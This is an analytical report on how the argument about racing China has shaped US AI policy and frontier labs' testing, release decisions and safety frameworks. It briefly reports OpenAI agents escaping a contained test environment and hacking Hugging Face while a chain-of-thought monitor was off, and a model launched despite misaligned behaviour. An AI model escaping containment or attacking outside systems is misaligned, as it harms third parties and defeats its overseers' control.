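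Competition with China was only one of the objections to the bill. Well-known researchers including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it. According to Fortune (2024), opponents complained that its language was vague, that developers might be liable for what customers did with their models, and that it would hurt startups and open-source developers while concentrating power in a few rich companies. But The Nation (2024) found that no major AI company supported the bill, and that Google and Meta opposed it unusually strongly.

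Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. Critics had raised so many objections that nobody can say how much the one about China mattered. It was most plausible as an extension of the complaint about open-source software. If legal risk stopped American companies from publishing their models, developers elsewhere might build on Chinese ones. Two years later, most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese even without the bill.

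### OpenAI's submission and the AI Action Plan

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

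R1 can't have been the reason for the decision, since Trump had promised it beforehand. R1's success also doesn't show that sharing test results had slowed any American company. Chinese developers were already subject to binding rules. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to file their algorithms with the state and undergo security assessments. Beijing had dropped a blanket licensing requirement from an earlier draft, and most of what remains serves political censorship more than safety.

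The White House then asked for advice on a national AI plan. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy proposal, by Transformer's count. The company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." It wanted looser copyright rules, faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI. It also wanted Washington to protect developers from a "patchwork" of state laws, and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

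The complaint that fifty states might make fifty different laws is reasonable, but a strict federal law would solve that problem just as well as a voluntary partnership, and competition with China doesn't explain why OpenAI preferred the partnership. Google likewise asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also appealed to the rivalry with China, but one of its requests was that the government develop the ability to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which points towards more oversight.

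The AI Action Plan, published that July, resembled OpenAI's submission in several respects. It called for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state regulation and buying more AI for the government. But Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in January, before OpenAI made its submission. OpenAI was largely telling the administration what it already believed, and probably did more to add specific requests to that belief than to create it.

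In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill, but the ban did not become law. Supporters had warned that without it the United States would lose to China.

Companies have since paid to promote the argument. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the race with China, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead." Meta also started two super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. One focuses on AI policy in California and the other on state candidates who share Meta's views. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman launched another super PAC, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. It promises to oppose policies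 that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

This spending gives candidates a reason to repeat the claim even if they have not thought about it. It also makes OpenAI's position harder to distinguish from those of its executives. Brockman helped start a committee that opposes many AI rules, while OpenAI supported the next federal attempt at oversight.

### The executive order that Trump postponed

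By the spring of 2026, parts of the administration wanted some oversight of frontier models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed the financial industry with its ability to find weaknesses in software, and in April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned Wall Street's chief executives to warn them about it. Officials then drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

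Most of the draft told federal agencies to protect their own computer systems. Its most disputed section asked them to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before releasing it. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. The draft also stated that this section did not authorise a licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, call the draft about as mild as a serious government response could be.

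Trump was to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, with technology executives beside him. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order. He said that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the order "could have been a blocker". Hegseth's January memo had applied the word "blocker" to testing.

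Reporters soon traced the decision to David Sacks, who had left his White House post. According to press accounts collected in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), he phoned Trump that morning without telling White House staff and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Officials had thought Sacks supported the order, but the night before the ceremony he began to object that the voluntary reviews could one day become mandatory.

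Accounts differ on who else was involved. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Zuckerberg also made last-minute calls. Musk denied it, saying that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign the order, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. But sources told Axios, in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The industry was divided on the order, which OpenAI supported, according to Semafor.

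China may also not have been the real reason. One of Axios' sources said that the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation", and that it was "just something doomers wanted". Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) mentioned that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Trump gave the race as his reason, and several outlets report that Sacks urged it on him in private, but the public record doesn't establish that Trump would have signed if nobody had mentioned China.

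Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days late. According to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), the text is nearly identical to the leaked draft, but the period of government access is shorter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) allows access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners may receive the model before the public does, so the government could still have access more than 30 days before public release. Technology companies had reportedly pushed for 14 days.

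Some objections to the original 90 days were reasonable. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a developer who took part would release its models later than one who refused. They also doubt that the government had enough staff to review every model in time, since developers had recently released six in three months. An official who helps choose which companies get early access can also favour some over others.

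The argument about competition with China is weaker. Postponing a release doesn't have to delay training the next model. Chinese companies can't copy a model's answers until they can use the model, and American banks and hospitals would have had time to fix the weaknesses it found. The developer most likely to lose from a 90-day wait was one whose American competitor chose not to wait. This is a problem with a voluntary scheme, but it comes from the race between developers, and a mandatory scheme would solve it.

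### The Regulation Sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, the law professor who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the reasoning behind these episodes the "Regulation Sacrifice". He defines it as the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from regulating now. A country should therefore "win first, tidy up later." Abiri thinks this makes sense only if three things are true:

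1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Regulation slows developers enough to matter.
3. Being first makes a country safer than hasty, lightly governed deployment makes it less safe.

He rejects all three. Against the first, he argues that AI spreads quickly. The cost of running AI models fell 280-fold in about two years, researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers, and about two-thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open source. He concludes that leads last for months. This matches most measurements so far, though recursive self-improvement could change that.

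Abiri stresses that a short lead makes winning less valuable, but it also means that a fairly short delay could lose the lead altogether. The rapid spread of AI also weakens his third argument, in which he warns that deregulation will put the ability to make biological weapons "in everyone's hands". If Chinese developers publish models only months behind the American ones, strict American rules would delay that danger without preventing it. The delay would still be useful because governments could use it to prepare, but it would be less useful than Abiri implies.

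Much of the research he cites against the second premise finds that environmental rules have generally had small effects on companies' competitiveness. But a car factory is not much like an AI developer, so Alexander's estimate, which is about AI rules, is better evidence for the same conclusion, at least for rules as light as California's.

Abiri also argues against a position that few politicians and executives take, that speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk. In 2025 Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." Nearly every rule takes some time to follow, so a company with this more moderate-sounding position can accept regulation in principle and still oppose each bill that comes up.

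A better test is how much danger a rule must remove to justify its delay. Suppose that the harm to the United States grows in proportion to the share of its lead it loses, and that a rule uses up 1 percent of the lead, roughly Alexander's figure. If losing the whole lead would be as bad as an AI disaster, the rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of a disaster by more than one percentage point. If losing the lead would be only a fifth as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2 points. A six-month halt that used up two-thirds of a nine-month lead would have to lower the chance of a disaster by 67 points in the first case and 13 in the second.

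The Regulation Sacrifice is therefore a fairly strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a weak one against a modest testing law. People who use it rarely distinguish between the two, and Trump applied it to a voluntary scheme.

Abiri's title refers to the further danger that each country's deregulation encourages the other's. There is at least anecdotal evidence of this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant complained that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

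### One premise, opposite policies

People who believe in the race with China disagree about which policies it requires, which suggests that it doesn't clearly require any particular ones. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that Chinese developers fall further behind. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company stands to gain from its own recommendation, as do most of the others that have cited China.

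| Who cites the race | What they recommend | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Chinese competitors with less computing power |
| Nvidia | Chip sales abroad, including to China | More customers |
| OpenAI | A voluntary federal partnership in place of state laws, and looser copyright rules | Fewer obligations and cheaper training data |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Military contracts |
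| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | No patchwork of state laws | Fewer obligations for Meta |

David Sacks, a White House adviser in the Trump administration, said that America wins the race if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. These views are consistent, but an official who holds both has little reason to object to a few weeks of testing. A delay that short might matter in a sprint to AGI, but it hardly matters in a decades-long contest to sell chips and software.

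### The part played by people worried about AI safety

According to Transformer, people and organisations whose main concern was catastrophe, and not only companies, helped bring the idea of a race to AGI to Washington. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank whose alumni helped design the 2022 chip controls. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Jason Matheny, who served on the national commission and then in Biden's White House, had earlier studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published *Racing to the Precipice*.

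After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, three ideas from these circles became popular among officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power plants. By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China".

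Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The article's criticism of the foundation is more credible for that reason, but its criticism of companies that the foundation's allies want to regulate is perhaps less credible.

Most of these people did not want weaker safety rules. In 2023 Amodei told a Senate hearing that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. Abiri treats this as an argument for acceleration over regulation. That seems unfair, since someone can reject a pause and still want testing requirements. Supporters of chip controls hoped that slowing China down would give American developers more time to be careful.

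But the people who feared a reckless race had helped make the race respectable, and they couldn't control how others used the idea that America must beat China. Once officials had accepted it, a new administration could keep racing and discard Biden's safety rules, even without believing in AGI. It isn't obvious that the benefits of the chip controls outweighed this harm. A defender of their approach could reply that companies would have used China as an argument against regulation anyway, as Zuckerberg did in 2018, before AGI was a serious topic in Washington.

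### Sincere belief and commercial interest

Samm Sacks calls it "an open secret in DC" that almost any proposal can succeed if its supporters connect it with China. This gives people a reason to mention China even if they have no opinion about it. Yet many people who gain from the argument surely believe it, and most of the public evidence is consistent with either sincere belief or opportunism. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He could be profiting from the fear he helped to spread, or he could believe his own forecast enough to bet on it.

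More useful evidence would come from cases in which fear of China would lead a company to support one policy and commercial interest another. Nvidia would be very convincing if it supported export controls, which by one estimate cost it $8 billion of sales in a single quarter. Anthropic's support for the controls is less informative because it doesn't sell chips. OpenAI's support for the May order counts somewhat in its favour, since early government access could have delayed its releases. But the order could also have helped OpenAI by heading off stricter rules.

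The New Yorker profile describes an internal proposal by Brockman for OpenAI to make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, said the goal was to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to give OpenAI money. The company dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that Brockman says he wasn't serious and that OpenAI called the description "ridiculous". If the account is accurate, the proposal is hard to reconcile with a deep fear of Chinese AGI, because someone with that fear would not invite China to bid.

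Whether someone says the same thing to different audiences is a weaker test of sincerity. Kanchwala reports that Altman stressed national competition to government officials and careful international coordination to people worried about safety. A sincere person might do this too, since people emphasise what their listeners care about. If he had told the two groups incompatible things about what China was doing, that would be stronger evidence of insincerity.

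Even without leaked documents, legislators can ask a company that opposes a bill because of China how many days the bill would delay it, how it arrived at that figure, and what it would accept instead. A company that fears losing the race should be able to answer, and should drop its objection if the delay is trivial or a change to the bill would remove it, while one that mostly wants to avoid regulation will tend to find another reason to object. Even then, its claim about China could be true, so someone still has to check it, as the intelligence officials did in 2017.

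## How competition affects testing and release

If AI companies can regulate themselves, as House Speaker Johnson says, they should test their models properly even when a competitor is about to launch one. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether they do, most of it about OpenAI and much of it from anonymous employees and testers.

### From a trained model to a release

Companies organise the work differently, but a frontier model usually goes through five steps:

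1. Staff test what the model can do, especially whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. They give it tools and many attempts, and sometimes retrain it so that it stops refusing, because a determined attacker would do the same. Testers in a hurry make fewer attempts, or test an earlier snapshot of the model while training continues.
2. Outside testers look for similar dangers. OpenAI, for instance, has asked independent researchers and the American and British government institutes, CAISI and AISI, to test its models, according to *Artificially incautious*. Outsiders need a nearly finished model, so they often start late and have the least time if the launch date doesn't move.
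3. Engineers add safeguards, colleagues try to defeat them, and the engineers fix what failed. A deadline reduces the number of rounds.
4. A group of staff reviews the results and advises executives, who decide whether to launch. Advice to wait is much harder to give, and to take, once the company has chosen a date.
5. The company publishes a safety report, often called a system card or model card. Outsiders can't judge the earlier steps without it, but customers can use the model without it, so it is easy to postpone.

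More time helps testers partly because rare behavior takes many attempts to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who make 500 attempts have a 39 percent chance of seeing it, while those who make 3,000 have a 95 percent chance. Automation can make up for lost days, since a computer can run thousands of attempts overnight, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

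### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush through new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. Before those tests began, the company had invited staff to celebrate the launch. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* described the report as the latest in a growing list of complaints about the company.

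OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners", though it admitted that the launch had been stressful. An employee on the team responsible for the tests said that testing took a single week, which was tight but long enough to finish every test.

That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's conference, and that safety staff, who had nine days, had no time to double-check their work. A later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and get them to do dangerous or illegal things.

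This is the most complete case on record because it includes a rival, a date chosen with that rival in mind, and a problem that the hurried tests missed. But it depends on anonymous sources, and the problem they described didn't lead to any known disaster.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week with new models, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. Some researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

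OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which answers part of the complaint. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities had been discovered only two months into testing, and faster automated tests might never have found them. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's recently updated safety policy when a reporter for the newsletter Obsolete asked about the cuts. A former employee told Obsolete that safety work at OpenAI was so "siloed" that even insiders couldn't tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

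Six months is a generous baseline, though, because GPT-4 was a large advance on anything OpenAI had sold before. By 2025 the company was releasing several models a year, many of them smaller improvements, so some reduction in testing time per model was reasonable. It would be easier to tell whether the reduction went too far if OpenAI published how many hours testers spent on each test and what they would have done with another month.

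METR, a nonprofit that tested OpenAI's o3 shortly before its release that April, complained publicly in milder terms. It wrote that it had evaluated the model in a "relatively short time" and with only simple software around it, and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance. Its results were therefore closer to a minimum for what o3 could do. A rushed test of dangerous abilities tends to make a model look safer than it is.

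City AM names the competitors as Google, Meta and xAI, Musk's AI company. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) adds DeepSeek, but doesn't attribute this to any of the eight sources. TechBriefly's readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had cut its testing because of competition from China, although the people complaining had described competition among American companies.

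### Safety reports that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. A short model card followed about three weeks later. Calling a model experimental is a weak excuse for not publishing a safety report when the public can already use it, because the label doesn't reduce any danger the model poses.

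xAI launched Grok 4 that July, also without a report. According to TechCrunch, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called this "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also criticised it. Both worked for competitors, but the missing report was easy for anyone to verify. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August.

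Neither company blamed a rival for the delay. Competition could explain why both launched when they did, but it doesn't fully explain why the reports were late. If the tests were complete, a few people could have written up the results in a week or two, which needn't have delayed the launch any longer than that. It seems more likely that the reports were a low priority. The tests may also have been less complete than the companies implied, which outsiders could have checked if the reports had been prompt.

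### OpenAI in the summer of 2026

OpenAI has since confirmed part of what the anonymous sources described. In July 2026, Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that "release cycles have come down greatly". Chen wrote that the shorter cycles made safety work harder to coordinate than ever.

The memo announced that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a vice-president in charge of both research and safety. Chen said this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That is plausible, but the change also means that people who may need to object to a launch now work for an executive who is also responsible for research. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had already disbanded two safety teams in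 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of them, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

In the same week, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and disclosed that it showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. The company had found the problem in testing and decided to launch anyway. More testing time would not have changed that decision unless it had also produced a fix.

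The summer attack by OpenAI's agents, which Amodei described in his essay, happened during testing. The agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Time cover story, OpenAI already had a tool that could have given a warning by monitoring the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, but hadn't switched it on because it had underestimated the models.

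The reason given for the missing safeguard is misjudgement, not a deadline. A team with more time might have questioned its assumptions, though that is a guess. The incident also complicates the usual call for more testing, because a powerful model can do damage during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar announcements about a week apart, and both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections, according to PBS.

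### Coxon's testimony

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

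According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it operated under. He did not accuse either of faking it. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). This makes his sincerity easy to believe. However, he worked on training models, so he isn't necessarily an authority on launch decisions, and he did not describe any specific test that Anthropic had shortened.

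The best-known replies came from colleagues who largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that developers keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly for fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks's statement is unusually direct evidence that the racing argument influences what a safety-focused company does, as well as what executives say in Washington. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay asking the whole industry to slow down.

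### Robinson's testimony

David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, in which he called the company's culture "broken".

Robinson criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow more serious as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes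 him as saying he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

He also said that he and his colleagues, who were meant to provide caution, were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes." A safety team this busy can finish every required test without ever finding time to ask whether the tests are good enough. This may be a more harmful effect of constant launches than shorter testing periods, though it is harder to measure.

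An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was strengthening security in its test environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. He added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." That was true, since OpenAI had shelved a new version of its Astra model that same week because it failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson could accept this and still object, because catching one bad model before launch doesn't give a company the layers of protection he wanted.

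In the quoted passages, Robinson blames the pace of launches and a lack of experience, and doesn't name a competitor or China. But he wanted "stronger incentives for safety" to come from outside the company, which implies that OpenAI couldn't fix the problem alone. Bot Mutiny also notes that he had hired a public relations firm, which he disclosed himself. Hiring the firm shows that he wanted attention for his argument, but has little bearing on whether the argument is right.

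### Releases that companies delayed or restricted

If racing always won, developers would release every model as soon as they could sell it. Several times in 2026, they did not.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. It waited until June to offer the public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, but the delay did it fairly little harm because it was ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. A developer with that large a lead has room to take precautions, as the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict.

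OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a better test, because OpenAI was behind. Time put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion, and Altman admitted that his company had fallen behind where it wanted to be in both products and pretraining. Yet in August OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" hacking abilities (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence from tests of Astra. When OpenAI prepared to release the model in September, it reserved the full hacking abilities for a limited group of testers (Fried 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The cancelled launch followed a few weeks later.

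OpenAI was also under exceptional pressure to be careful that summer. Its agents had just attacked another company, and a second incident would have been disastrous for its reputation and its planned stock market listing. Even then, OpenAI showed only partial restraint. Nolan reports that on 28 August, while Astra was still waiting for release, the company began training a significantly more powerful model. The News International reports that it later stopped training its most advanced models.

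In the third example, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to criminals. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Filtering the training data was sensible because Moonshot intended to publish the model's weights. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its tendency to refuse requests, but adding knowledge it never learned takes more work.

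Moonshot gave up a modest amount of performance that it could have advertised, even though no American competitor or government is known to have demanded this. The model it released was still a far better hacking tool than its previous one, which had scored 33 percent. But the decision counts against the argument that American developers can't risk taking precautions because Chinese developers never will.

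When one company shows restraint, its competitors may not follow. Axios reports that when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, within hours OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use and surveillance. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some uses, but it may mostly have changed which company's model the Pentagon bought.

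### How far racing caused corner-cutting

The evidence is fairly clear that OpenAI spent less time testing each model in 2025 than in 2023, and that its releases sped up again by 2026. The Financial Times' sources and Chen's memo support this, although the sources and Chen had opposite reasons for saying so. Competition was also likely a major cause. Executives reportedly set GPT-4o's launch date with Google in mind, and Marks says that fear of competitors affects what developers do. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Connor Martin says the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance about the other.

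There is much weaker evidence on how much less safe the models became. Nobody has traced a serious public harm to a test that a developer skipped because a rival was close. Such a link would be hard to prove because outsiders rarely know which tests a company planned and then dropped. Employees who could tell them have reason to be careful. The day before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

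Competition also isn't the only reason to hurry. A company without rivals would still want revenue, and both OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public. Some failures had other causes. OpenAI left its monitoring tool off because it misjudged its models, and if Robinson is right that the company lacks experience, it would still lack it without competitors. Racing probably made these mistakes more likely and harder to correct.

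The Astra and Mythos decisions show that competition doesn't force a developer to release a dangerous model, so executives who say they have no choice are exaggerating. Both companies held models back when the danger was obvious, specific and likely to embarrass them. Most of the examples of haste involve dangers that were uncertain at the time, and developers would have needed longer tests to find out about them.

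Hardly any of this evidence concerns China. The insiders who describe shortened testing or hurried launches talk about commercial deadlines and other developers, and the competitors named in accounts of the cuts are nearly all American. Launching GPT-4o a day before Google's conference, for example, did not help the United States stay ahead of China. Axios does mention rivalry with China as one source of pressure on the companies.

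## Safety policies that loosen when competitors do not follow

The leading developers have all published safety policies, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Meta and xAI. Some of these policies let a developer take less care if its competitors do.

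A safety policy connects a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a promise. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they work like this for biological weapons:

1. A model crosses the threshold, which OpenAI calls "High", if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training to create a known biological threat.
2. OpenAI tests for this with automated questions about each stage of making and releasing a pathogen. If the results are worrying or unclear, slower studies can follow, such as laboratory experiments run by outsiders.
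3. A model at this level needs safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access, as well as security against theft.
4. OpenAI promises not to release the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. At a higher level, "Critical", it promises to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

The first three parts accomplish little unless the developer keeps the promise in the fourth. A competitor clause makes that promise depend on what other developers do.

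### The clauses in force in December 2026

OpenAI's clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area, but only after judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support this. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, executives decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

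Another passage could weaken these conditions. Whenever the staff group assesses a model's safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major launches, but the passage does not require it to stay safer than its rivals. Executives could therefore make allowance for a careless competitor in a routine launch decision without formally using the clause.

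OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had expected to do this before any model reached the Critical level. But OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for hacking. The April 2025 version still seems to be in force.

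Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers competitors as part of its ordinary decision about whether a risk is acceptable, rather than under a separate clause. Before releasing a model that people could misuse, Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Google can also accept less protection against theft than it recommends, for instance if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" of similar ability. The passage doesn't require Google to disclose that it relied on such a comparison. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

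Google has become firmer in one respect. An earlier version of its safety framework warned that Google's adoption of the whole framework "may depend on whether" other organisations adopted similar measures. The April 2026 version drops this warning and says only that some measures protect society much less if other developers don't adopt them too.

Anthropic's clause works in the opposite direction. Instead of promising strong safeguards and then listing reasons to lower them, the company makes fewer firm promises and lists situations in which it would do more. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it commits to delaying development and release in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research:

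- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

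Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation the racing argument describes. The second lapses if even one competitor is careless, or so secretive that Anthropic can't tell. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model in November. The policy did not require a delay in a close race. A page Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists the July version, 3.4, as current.

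| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival has a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards | Similar public models have few safeguards, or similar models have no better security | The industry's risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others |
| Who decides | Executives, advised by senior staff and overseen by a board committee | Google, internally | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, plus the board and a trust if the comparison plays a major role |
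| What the developer may relax | Safeguards in the same area of danger | Safeguards against misuse, and security against theft | It may go ahead without meeting its own recommendations for the industry |
| What it must publish | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger | Nothing specific to the comparison | How it compares with rivals, how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation |

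The trust in the last column is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic may redact parts of what it publishes.

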